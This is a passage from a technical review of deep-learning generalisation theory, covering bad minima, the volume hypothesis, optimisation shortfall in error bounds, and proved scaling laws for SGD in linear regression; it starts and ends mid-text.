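Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case. With plain SGD, the generalisation gap was 0.15 from the random start and 0.44 from the memorised one. A bound that covers every ResNet18 with no training errors on these images must therefore be at least 0.44, almost three times the gap that plain SGD normally produces from a random start. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with three other architectures and three other datasets, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by as much as 40 points. A bound that depends on the weights could in principle differ between the two networks, since those that generalised badly had larger norms.

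Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. From a random start, plain SGD moved them 0.95 to fit the true labels and 0.87 to memorise the random ones, so bad networks are about as close to a typical starting point as good ones. When it started from the weights that had memorised the random labels, plain SGD moved them only 0.21 to fit the true labels, which they interpret as a minimal repair of a bad model.

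With all three additions, the distance was 3.9 times the length of the final weights from the random start and 12.4 times from the memorised start. The second figure probably overstates how much the network changed. To be that far away, the starting weights must have been at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones, so much of the movement was shrinkage. In a network with batch normalisation, such as ResNet18, shrinking the weights of most layers has almost no effect on the predictions.

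Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than previously thought. Their table only partly supports this. Momentum alone recovers nearly all the lost test accuracy, but it does not penalise complexity and is normally considered part of the optimiser. At the usual setting of 0.9, it makes steps up to ten times longer when successive gradients agree, and Liu and colleagues note that very large learning rates might also let plain SGD escape a bad initialisation. Regularisation also can't explain why plain SGD reaches 84.8% test accuracy from random weights, because that run used none.

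### Searching for bad minima

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) searched directly for minima that fit the training set but fail on other data. It added a second term to the training loss that is low when the network misclassifies a separate "poison" set of examples from the same source as the training set. Gradient descent on the sum finds such minima.

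On the SVHN house-number dataset, a ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training. Both networks started from the same weights and reached 100% training accuracy. The poison examples came from a large extra set, not from the test set, so 28.2% is a fair estimate of accuracy on new images. A bound on test error that covers both networks must therefore be at least about 72%, although the ordinary network's error was 2.9%. On a small two-dimensional problem, Huang and colleagues started the same search from points along the path of an ordinary training run and found a bad minimum near each point.

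They argue that ordinary training misses these minima because the basins around them have so little volume. They measured how far the weights could move from a minimum in 3,000 random directions before the loss passed a cutoff, and calculated the basin's volume from those distances. For SVHN, the basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce such a ratio, because volume grows as the radius to the power of the number of weights. With 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 network, a radius 9% larger is enough.

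These measurements compare individual basins, so bad basins could still fill more space in total if there were enough of them. Huang and colleagues also concede that they don't know the right definition of volume, since rescaling a network's weights can change the volume without changing any prediction.

### Guessing the weights

A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some minima rather than others without any explicit penalty. The standard examples come from linear models. In regression, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest norm. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin. Many researchers believe that some similar bias explains why deep networks generalise.

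In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) instead proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises well. They tested this with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. Because the method uses no gradients, it can't have the implicit bias of gradient descent.

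Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, since randomly guessing weights that fit a larger set would take too many attempts. Coin tosses would match 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, though guessed networks may do better. Chiang and colleagues report that the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

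The comparison included only networks with similar training loss after normalising the weights. In slides for the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues explain that without this restriction SGD would do "much much better", because most guessed networks have a higher loss. The restriction weakens the result considerably, because the volume hypothesis is about typical networks that fit the data, which usually have a high normalised loss.

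Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another reason for the similar results. They generated 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. Such large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradients almost vanish once the training images are classified correctly, and training stops with a small margin. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its predictions the same. When they used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, nearly all of them improved.

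Gradient descent therefore has a real implicit bias in this experiment, but guessing weights at random already gains 33 of the 46 points by which well-initialised SGD beats a coin toss. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute the success of random guessing to the architecture, which makes most settings of the weights compute simple functions. They could reproduce the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to lack this bias towards simple functions. They write that bad solutions with low loss exist, but random sampling is unlikely to find them.

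### A bound for the typical minimiser

The PAC-Bayes approach can turn the volume of fitting networks into a guarantee. Let s be the probability that one random guess fits all n training examples. The prior P is the distribution of guesses, and Q is the same distribution restricted to guesses that fit. Restricting P to a set of probability s multiplies its density there by 1/s, so KL(Q‖P) = log(1/s). The training error is zero, and the relative-entropy form of the bound becomes

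average population risk ≤ 1 − exp( −(log 1/s + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The bound depends on s, the share of networks that fit all n training labels. If the labels are binary and networks fit them no more often than coin tosses would, s is 2^(−n) and the bound is no better than guessing. If s is 2^(−n/10), the bound approaches 7% as n grows. The bound applies to the average test error of all the networks that fit the training data, not to the worst one, so a bad minimum with a tiny volume barely affects it.

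Peleg and Hein estimated s by counting guesses. As they widened the networks, s stayed the same, and so did the test accuracy of guessed networks, apart from a slight rise in one case. Deeper networks had a lower s and lower accuracy. The bound therefore gives the right direction for both changes in guessed networks, but not in networks trained with SGD, which improved with width.

### Counting networks with more data

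Guess and check is limited to a few dozen examples, but physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given property without finding them by chance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) applies one of these, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The algorithm moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of training and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes later moves to that combination less likely. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give an estimate of how many networks have each one.

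Pakman and colleagues used up to 600 training images from ten classes, and some runs took more than 600 hours. For the smallest of their three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The last column shows the test error of the typical fitting network divided by the test error from gradient descent.

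| Dataset and training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

The advantage of gradient descent, measured in percentage points, shrinks as data are added, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that its bias matters most when data are scarce. But both test errors are falling, so their difference would shrink even if their ratio stayed constant. On MNIST the ratio is higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures, while on Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether gradient descent would still matter with 50,000 images.

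Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets. In many of the models Yang and colleagues examined, the most common networks with low training loss generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough. A small earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), had also found that typical networks that fit the training data had much higher test accuracy than normally trained ones.

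Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume around individual trained networks and found that it was smaller around those that had overfitted, which they consider consistent with the volume hypothesis. Like Huang and colleagues, they measured the regions around particular networks, not the total volume of good and bad ones.

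*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to reproduce an unknown matrix from partial measurements. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, even where gradient descent generalises well, but better as the number of matrices grows. Peleg and Hein had found that width had no effect and depth was harmful, while in Pakman and colleagues' experiments wider networks usually did better. The volume of good solutions evidently depends on the architecture and the task.

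There is also a setting where almost every fitting network is perfect. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, assume that the network can represent the target function exactly and that the labels, which are real numbers, contain no noise. If the network has D weights, and the settings that reproduce the target everywhere form a set of dimension D*, then

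D − D* + 1 examples

are enough for a randomly chosen fitting network to have zero population risk with probability 1. The idea is that each new example removes at least one dimension of wrong solutions until none of positive volume remain. A network with a million weights and a 999,000-dimensional set of correct settings needs at most 1,001 examples. Bad minima may still exist, but they have zero volume, so a worst-case bound would have to cover them and a random draw would never find one. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. It also doesn't cover classification, because a correct label only restricts a score to a range and may not remove any dimension.

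### Problems where every minimiser fails

The set of minimisers also depends on the loss and on limits on the weights. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks that minimise cross-entropy with all weights between −1 and 1, in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*. Suppose a network with W₀ hidden units can classify the whole data source correctly with a fixed margin. Then, with high probability, every minimiser is accurate if the network's width is at least a constant times W₀ and the number of examples is at least a constant times W₀². The constants depend on the input size, the margin and the desired accuracy. The result places no upper limit on the width.

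This is compatible with the bad minima that Liu, Huang and their colleagues found. When the weights are bounded, a network cannot lower its cross-entropy indefinitely by scaling up its scores, so a network that classifies every training example correctly, but only by a small margin, is not a minimiser. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some data sources, every minimiser generalises poorly when there are fewer training examples than a constant times the width needed to represent the source.

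*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) rules out, in a simpler setting, the explanation that no method could learn from so few examples. In stochastic convex optimisation, a model is a vector of d weights with length at most 1. The loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so it has no local minima above the global one. The loss also changes by no more than the distance the weights move. With n examples, SGD can reach a population risk within about 1/√n of the best possible on every such problem, whatever the value of d.

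Burla and Livni prove that for every sample size n there is a learning problem of dimension 6n with the following property. With probability at least 1/2, every model whose training loss is within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum has a population risk that exceeds the best possible by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The training loss has only one exact minimiser, so no implicit bias could select a better one.

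1. The data source has 2n possible examples, so a training set of size n misses at least half of them.
2. One group of 2n weights acts as a record. The loss is lowest when these weights indicate which examples were in the training set.
3. The other 4n weights can hold a codeword. For each training set, some codeword adds nothing to the loss on the examples in that set, but raises the loss on all the others.
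4. A further term slightly lowers the loss when the codeword matches the record.

The minimiser therefore fits the training set and fails on everything else. The reduction in step 4 is only of order n^(−3/2), so it need not affect a method that stops about 1/√n above the minimum.

An earlier construction had this property only when the number of weights d was exponential in the number of examples n, and even slightly relaxing exact minimisation admitted good solutions. Vitaly Feldman had asked whether d proportional to n would be enough. It could not be much smaller, because the excess risk of any exact minimiser is at most of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, which is small when n is far larger than d.

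For gradient descent on the full training set, the outcome depends on the learning rate η and the number of steps T. On a problem with d = 6n, the excess risk is at least of order

min( √(ηT / n^(3/2)), 1 ) whenever ηT > √n.

This example uses n = 10,000 and ignores constants. With η = 10^(−6) and T = 100 million steps, ηT is 100 and the lower bound on excess risk is 0.01, equal to the 1/√n that SGD achieves. If ηT reaches a million, through longer training or a higher learning rate, the excess risk no longer shrinks with n. The theory is less precise between these values. The best upper bound on the generalisation gap is of order η√T + ηT/n, so at ηT = 10,000 its second term is 1, while the lower bound on excess risk is 0.1.

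Burla and Livni construct a different loss for each n, and their lower bounds don't apply to smooth losses, so we can't infer from these results how a typical problem behaves. The results do show that convexity and a very low training loss cannot guarantee a low population risk when there are several times more weights than examples. The methods that succeed on every such problem, including SGD, minimisation with a penalty on the norm and gradient descent with a small ηT, do not need to get closer than about n^(−1/2) to the lowest training loss. It is still unknown whether every model can fail at some tolerance between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2).

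## Gradient descent that stops short of the lowest training error

In Burla and Livni's examples, stopping training a little above the lowest training loss works better than reaching it. Many theorems about neural networks describe the exact empirical risk minimiser (ERM), often over a class that limits the number of nonzero weights or the size of the weights. If gradient descent ends at a different network, the rate in such a theorem may not apply to it, even if every assumption about the data holds.

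### Exact training is hard in the worst case

A neural network's training loss is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent can stop at a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss but a large one would. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David includes a theorem that finding the ERM is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer of three sign units. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm, such as deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours. The proof encodes colouring problems as training sets. It rules out a fast method that finds the ERM for every training set, unless those other problems also have fast algorithms, but it doesn't show that photographs are hard to fit.

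*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) reviews similar results about gradient descent. With a suitably chosen training set, even a single neuron can have many bad local minima, and in high dimensions a random start almost always leads to one. Some hardness results also hold under assumptions about the data source, but the ones the paper cites don't apply when both the inputs and the labelling rule are simple. In practice, people don't attempt exact training. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) calls the least-squares problem for deep networks "prohibitively expensive".

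### Small networks that get stuck

Safran and Shamir tested gradient descent on a target that is itself a network, the sum of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The trained network is a sum of n ReLU units, with n at least k, so it can match the target exactly. The loss is half the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs. Because a formula gives this loss exactly, training in effect has unlimited data, and any error that remains is optimisation error.

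For each combination of sizes up to 20 units, the table gives the share of 1,000 randomly started gradient descent runs that ended in a bad local minimum.

| Units in target (k) | No extra units | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

The share reached 94% for a target of 20 units with no extra units. Adding a single extra unit helps less as the target grows, which suggests that targets with more than 18 units may need more than two extra units. Safran and Shamir also proved with computer assistance that these minima exist, so the runs had not just stopped early. In high enough dimensions, nearly all random targets with 6 to 20 units have such minima.

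However, the failed networks still come close to the target. In the three failed runs with six units, five of the units each ended up close to one target unit, while the sixth pointed away from the one it should have matched. For networks without extra units, the average loss at the bad minima was between 0.02 and 0.033, depending on size, or a mean squared error of 0.04 to 0.066. Each target unit contributes 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34 to the target's output variance, so the error is about 2.4% of the variance for six units and 1% for 20.

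Whether training gets stuck can depend on a detail of the architecture. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, study two classes that some weight vector w* separates with a margin of at least 1. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network, with a loss that is zero once an example has a margin of 1. Their main result is for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. In that case SGD always reaches zero training loss, and the number of updates it needs is at most

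M = ‖w*‖²/α² + (a term of order ‖w*‖² that depends on the learning rate),

however wide the network is. The final network depends only on the starting weights and the examples that caused updates. This makes it a short description of the data, and its error on new data is at most about 8M·log(n/δ)/n. In a test with 3,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units all reached zero training loss and generalised well.

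The bound on M goes to infinity as α approaches zero, where the leaky ReLU becomes an ordinary one. This at least partly reflects a real obstacle to training, because Brutzkus and colleagues show that with ordinary ReLUs every such training set has a local minimum with a loss above 1/2. They also show that width affects whether the network learns d perpendicular examples with the same label. Half of the 2k hidden units have a positive output weight. If none of these k units responds to an example at the start, the network never learns that example. This happens with probability 2^(−k) for each example. For 1,000 examples, SGD fails with at least 99% probability if k is at most 7, and succeeds with at least 99% probability if k is at least 18.

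### Units that never switch on

A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so its incoming weights never change. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, build a general theorem on this fact. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and squared loss, under three conditions:

- The inputs have a continuous density that is positive throughout the interior of a cube and zero outside it.
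- The best possible prediction is a continuous function of the input that the network cannot represent exactly.
- The first-layer weights and biases start as independent draws from one distribution, with positive density near zero. Its scale may vary as a power of the width.

As the width grows, the probability that SGD never approaches the lowest population risk in its class tends to 1. The same holds for SGD with momentum and for Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The proof shows that a network with an inactive unit cannot have the lowest risk, because using that unit would improve the fit, and that networks with more units are more likely to start with at least one inactive.

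How wide a network must be before it is likely to contain an inactive unit depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and all weights and biases start with a uniform distribution on the same interval around zero. A unit with d inputs is inactive if its bias is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of its weights' absolute values, which has probability 1/(2·(d+1)!). With one input this is 1/4, and a network of ten units has a 94% chance of containing an inactive one. With ten inputs it is about 1 in 80 million, so a network with a million units has only about a 1% chance. Images have far more than ten inputs, so this argument doesn't show that training on them misses the lowest risk at any realistic width, though it may do so for other reasons.

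The theorem also puts no lower limit on the size of the shortfall. When the network has one input, a quarter of its units are wasted, so it is like a network 25% narrower. If the excess risk of the best network falls as width^(−a), and training makes the best use of the remaining units, the waste multiplies the excess risk by (4/3)^a, which raises the prefactor but doesn't change the exponent. Jentzen and Riekert stress that SGD may still find local minima with a risk close to the lowest. They cite proofs of this for simplified cases, such as networks with one input where training changes only the biases.

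*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) extends the result to fully connected networks of any depth, but shows only that the risk has some positive probability of staying above the lowest possible value at every step. The theorem assumes that the activation function is constant on some interval but not everywhere, that the starting weights are independent and normally distributed, and that the best prediction is not the same for every input. It doesn't require the inputs to have a density, so the data source can be a finite training set, in which case the risk is the training loss.

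The proof uses the chance that every unit in a hidden layer is inactive, which makes the network's output constant. If the starting weights are centred on zero, each unit is inactive on any given input with probability 1/2, so a layer of w ReLUs is inactive on all inputs with probability at most 2^(−w). The chance that a network has an inactive layer is therefore at most about 10% for 100 layers of 10 units, and below 1 in 10^28 for 100 layers of 100 units. Do and colleagues also prove that the probability of failure tends to 1 for networks that are deep enough relative to their width, but practical networks are much too wide for inactive layers to matter.

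### How the shortfall enters an error bound

To find out what a shortfall does to a predicted rate, one needs a theorem that includes it. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, provides one. Each label is f₀(x) plus normal noise with variance 1, and f₀ is a composition of simpler functions. Suppose that the hardest of these to learn depends on t variables and has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, and that the others don't reduce this smoothness. The minimax rate for the excess risk is then

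φₙ = n^(−2β/(2β+t)).

The theorem concerns networks whose weights all lie between −1 and 1, with only about nφₙ·log n of them nonzero. For a method that returns a network in this class, the shortfall is

Δₙ = expected value of (training loss of the returned network − lowest training loss in the class).

It is zero for an exact ERM. Schmidt-Hieber proves that for any ε between 0 and 1,

(1 − ε)²·Δₙ − τ ≤ excess risk ≤ (1 + ε)²·(A + Δₙ) + τ,

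where A is the approximation error and τ limits the estimation error. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on ε, τ is the number of nonzero weights divided by n.

The upper bound is the usual sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation error. The lower bound is less common. It holds because the class is simple enough that training loss reliably indicates population risk, so a network that fits the training data worse than necessary also predicts worse. With the right network size, A and τ are both at most φₙ up to logarithmic factors. If Δₙ is smaller than that, the network achieves the minimax rate. If Δₙ is larger, the excess risk is proportional to Δₙ, and a better analysis of the same network could not give the minimax rate.

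For example, take β = 2 and t = 4, so that φₙ = n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk is about n^(−1/2) + Δₙ. Suppose the shortfall Δₙ stays at 0.05, about the mean squared error of Safran and Shamir's failed networks.

| Training examples | Excess risk, exact ERM | Excess risk, shortfall of 0.05 | Slope with the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
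| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.01 |

From the first row to the last, the error falls 100-fold for the exact ERM but only threefold with the shortfall. An optimisation error that looks harmless at 100 examples therefore accounts for almost all of the error at a million. If the shortfall shrank as n^(−0.2) instead, the excess risk would eventually shrink at that rate too, and the exponent would reflect the optimiser rather than the smoothness of the target.

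A fixed shortfall could go unnoticed when fitting a scaling law with a constant term. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, it would become part of E, the supposedly unavoidable loss, and the fitted exponent for data would still look correct. Δₙ is also hard to measure directly, because that requires knowing the lowest possible training loss. In the example, noise alone contributes about 1 to the training loss, so a final value of 1.05 might be the minimum or 0.05 above it.

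Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how fast Δₙ shrinks for SGD, but mentions an argument from the physics of disordered magnets which suggests that the losses of all local minima lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. A proof of this would bound Δₙ by the height of the band for every method that ends in a local minimum.

### When more data or more width closes the gap

Montanari and Saeed (2026) prove something similar for much simpler models in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*. Their models use the inputs only through a single weighted sum, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss need not be convex. The number of examples n and the number of weights d grow together at a fixed ratio. If the population risk has a unique minimiser, then typically, once n/d exceeds some constant, all local minima of the training loss have the same training loss and estimation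 error in the limit. Earlier results of this generality needed n to grow at least as fast as d·log d. Above the constant, the shortfall tends to zero for any method that reaches a local minimum.

Montanari and Saeed tested this with a form of linear regression whose loss levels off for large errors, so that outliers have little influence. They generated 30 datasets with 200 weights to fit, and ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each. Above a certain ratio of examples to weights, the runs on each dataset gave matching results, but below it the results differed widely. The change came at a lower ratio than the theorem guarantees, and the exact ratio is still a conjecture.

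Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, use a more general setting that includes two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units. They derive an upper bound on the expected number of local minima with any given properties. If the expected number tends to zero, such minima probably don't exist. Their proof that all minima are alike covers only strictly convex losses, which have at most one minimum anyway. Montanari and Saeed obtained their result by applying the same bound to non-convex losses, but only for models with a single weighted sum.

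More data cannot help if the population risk itself has bad local minima. This is the case for Safran and Shamir's networks without extra units, where the loss is already an average over all possible inputs. Montanari and Saeed cite a theorem that, under technical conditions and with enough data, the training loss has a local minimum near each well-defined local minimum of the population risk. Adding more examples would then not remove the bad minima from the training loss.

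In the opposite situation, where there are far more weights than examples, gradient descent can provably reach zero training loss if the network is wide enough. Squared loss cannot be negative, so a network with zero training loss must be an ERM of its own class, and its shortfall is known to be zero.

### Zero loss in the wrong class

A theorem about sparse networks still may not apply to a wide network with zero training loss. In the example with 10,000 training examples, φₙ is 0.01 and Schmidt-Hieber's networks have about 920 nonzero weights, ignoring constant factors. These networks normally cannot fit the noise in 10,000 labels, so the lowest training loss in the class is close to the noise variance of 1. The wide network fits the training data better than any network in the class, so it lies outside the class and neither the upper nor the lower bound covers it.

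A network trained to zero loss may still have low excess risk, but that depends on which of the many zero-loss networks training has found. A theorem about the minimiser with the smallest norm, or the minimiser of training loss plus a penalty, covers only a few of them. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit, so the bound of Koehler and colleagues applies. There is no general proof that gradient descent does the same for deep ReLU networks.

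One can meet Schmidt-Hieber's condition that all weights lie between −1 and 1 by resetting any weights outside this range after each training step. His sparsity condition is harder to meet, because it requires choosing which few hundred weights of a large network should be nonzero. Kohler and Krzyżak (2022), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, note that later work achieved the same kind of rate without requiring sparsity. But those results still assume an exact least-squares fit, and the networks have fewer weights than the very large ones used in practice.

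### Guarantees for gradient descent itself

Kohler and Krzyżak avoid the exact ERM altogether and prove a rate for a network trained by gradient descent. Their argument has four steps.

1. The network's output is a weighted sum of K small subnetworks. The subnetworks start with random weights, and the output weights start at zero.
2. If K is large enough, some weighted sum of the random subnetworks is very likely to approximate the target well.
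3. Training takes a limited number of very small steps, so the weights inside the subnetworks hardly move. The whole network therefore remains in a class of limited complexity.
4. With the inner weights almost fixed, gradient descent mainly has to choose the output weights, which is nearly a convex problem. It reaches a training loss close to that of the good weighted sum in step 2.

The proof compares the trained network with one good network near the starting point, not with the ERM, so it doesn't require exact training, which is hard. Kohler and Krzyżak even consider the ERM undesirable, citing their earlier finding that networks with the lowest possible training loss do not, in general, predict new data well. They limit the number of steps for that reason.

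For targets with smoothness p between 1/2 and 1 and d inputs, the excess risk falls at a rate close to n^(−1/(1+d)). This matches the minimax rate n^(−2p/(2p+d)) only when p = 1/2. With one input and p = 1, for example, the proved exponent is 1/2 and the minimax exponent is 2/3. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) proves the minimax rate for every p of at least 1/2, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

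These theorems require very large networks. The 2022 theorem uses K = n^(6d+r+2) subnetworks for n examples with d inputs, where r is the number of units per layer and must be at least 2d. With one input and 100 examples, that is at least 10^20 subnetworks, and the number of training steps grows faster than K^(3/2). In Kohler's theorem, for p = 1, K must grow faster than n^186 with one input and n^4678 with two. *Statistically guided deep learning* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2025) acknowledges that nobody could compute such an estimate.

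That paper proposes a version that can run on a computer. The algorithm uses the data to choose the step size and the number of steps, checking that the gradients stay small, that the final loss is at most slightly above the average along the way, and that the weights stay close to their starting values. With suitable settings, it has the same guaranteed rate. On simulated data with one input, it predicted better than several standard methods. The paper also gives a simple example in which ordinary training fails. A network with four layers of 20 logistic units, trained with Adam from a standard random start on 100 examples, learned only a constant. Drawing the starting weights from much wider intervals solved the problem.

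These theorems also describe a limited form of learning, because their guarantee doesn't depend on the network learning useful features in its hidden layers. Kohler shows that the rate stays the same if training changes only the output weights and leaves the subnetworks as they started.

The rate also depends on the full number of inputs, whereas Schmidt-Hieber's depends only on the number of variables in each component function. Suppose the target has 100 inputs and smoothness 2, and each of its component functions uses at most four variables. Ignoring logarithms, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much data for the exact sparse ERM and about 67 million times as much for the network trained by gradient descent. Kohler expects a modified network to do better when the target is a sum of functions of a few inputs each, but lists general compositions as an open problem.

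## Linear regression, where the scaling law can be proved

Kohler and Krzyżak's rates are only upper bounds. For a linear model trained with SGD, *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor, so the theory determines the slope of the scaling law.

They start from a conflict between textbooks and practice. For a model with M parameters and n training examples, a textbook bound typically has the form (leaving out constants)

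excess risk ≤ 1/M^p + 1/n^q + c(M)/n^r.

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the bias, the error that remains because the average trained model differs from the best one in the class. The third is the variance, the error due to noise in the training set, and c(M) grows with model size. If n is fixed and M keeps growing, this bound eventually rises. The fitted law of Hoffmann and colleagues has no term like the third and keeps falling.

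### A linear model with a power-law spectrum

In Lin and colleagues' set-up, each input is an infinite list of independent Gaussian numbers, and the i-th number has variance i^(−a), with a > 1. These variances are the spectrum of the data. The label is a weighted sum of the numbers plus noise with variance 1. The true weights are random, all with the same variance.

The learner doesn't see the list. It sees M features, each a fixed random mixture of all the coordinates, and trains one weight per feature, so M plays the role of network size. SGD starts from zero and goes through the n examples once, using squared loss. The step size starts at γ, which must be below some constant, and halves at regular intervals. Ignoring a logarithmic factor in n, the result is

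excess risk ≈ 1/M^(a−1) + 1/(γn)^((a−1)/a),

where ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants that depend only on a. The formula describes the average over the true weights and the training data, and it holds for nearly all choices of the random features when M is large. Unlike in the usual minimax lower bound, the source stays the same as n grows, so the exponents describe a real learning curve. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it gives the slope but not the level.

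Both terms measure missing signal. A model that ignores coordinate i adds i^(−a) to its risk. M features can capture about as much signal as the first M coordinates, and the rest add up to

(M+1)^(−a) + (M+2)^(−a) + … ≈ M^(1−a)/(a − 1),

which is the approximation error. The data term is the same sum, but it starts from the last coordinate that SGD has had time to learn.

For a = 2 the excess risk is about 1/M + 1/√n. Doubling the number of features halves the first term, while halving the second takes four times the data. Lin and colleagues simulated this case and fitted the risks with the kind of formula Hoffmann and colleagues used. The fitted exponents were 1.07 for M and 0.49 for n, compared with 1 and 1/2 in theory. For a = 1.5 they were 0.54 and 0.34, compared with 1/2 and 1/3. The exponents for M may be slightly too high because the simulated inputs had only 2,000 or 20,000 coordinates,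 and cutting off the infinite sum makes the approximation error fall faster than a power law.

The spectrum also determines whether there is a power law. Lin and colleagues show that if the variances fall as 1/(i·log² i), the data term falls only as 1/log n. Halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

### Where the variance goes

The model still has variance, and counting what SGD learns in one pass shows why the variance doesn't appear in the formula.

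1. Each update multiplies the error in the weight of coordinate i by about 1 − γ·i^(−a). After n updates, the error has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−γn·i^(−a)).
2. This factor is near 0 for coordinates well below k = (γn)^(1/a) and near 1 for those well above it. SGD therefore learns about k coordinates and hardly changes the others.
3. The coordinates it hasn't learned contribute a bias of about k^(1−a).
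4. Each learned coordinate also absorbs some label noise, which adds about 1/n to the risk, as when one estimates a single number from n noisy measurements. The variance is therefore about k/n, or M/n if the model has fewer than k features.
5. By the definition of k, 1/n equals γ·k^(−a), so the variance k/n equals γ·k^(1−a). This is only γ times the bias. If M is below k, the variance is less than γ times the approximation error.

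In a model with more than k features, SGD does not run long enough to learn the signal in the extra ones, so they absorb hardly any noise either. Lin and colleagues call this the implicit regularisation of SGD. An exact empirical risk minimiser lacks this regularisation. For Gaussian features and M < n − 1, label noise with variance 1 adds exactly M/(n − M − 1) to the risk of the least-squares fit. The table compares the two methods for a = 2, n = 10,000 and γ = 1, ignoring the unknown constants for SGD.

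| Features M | Approximation error | Variance, one pass of SGD | Variance, exact least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 9.0 |

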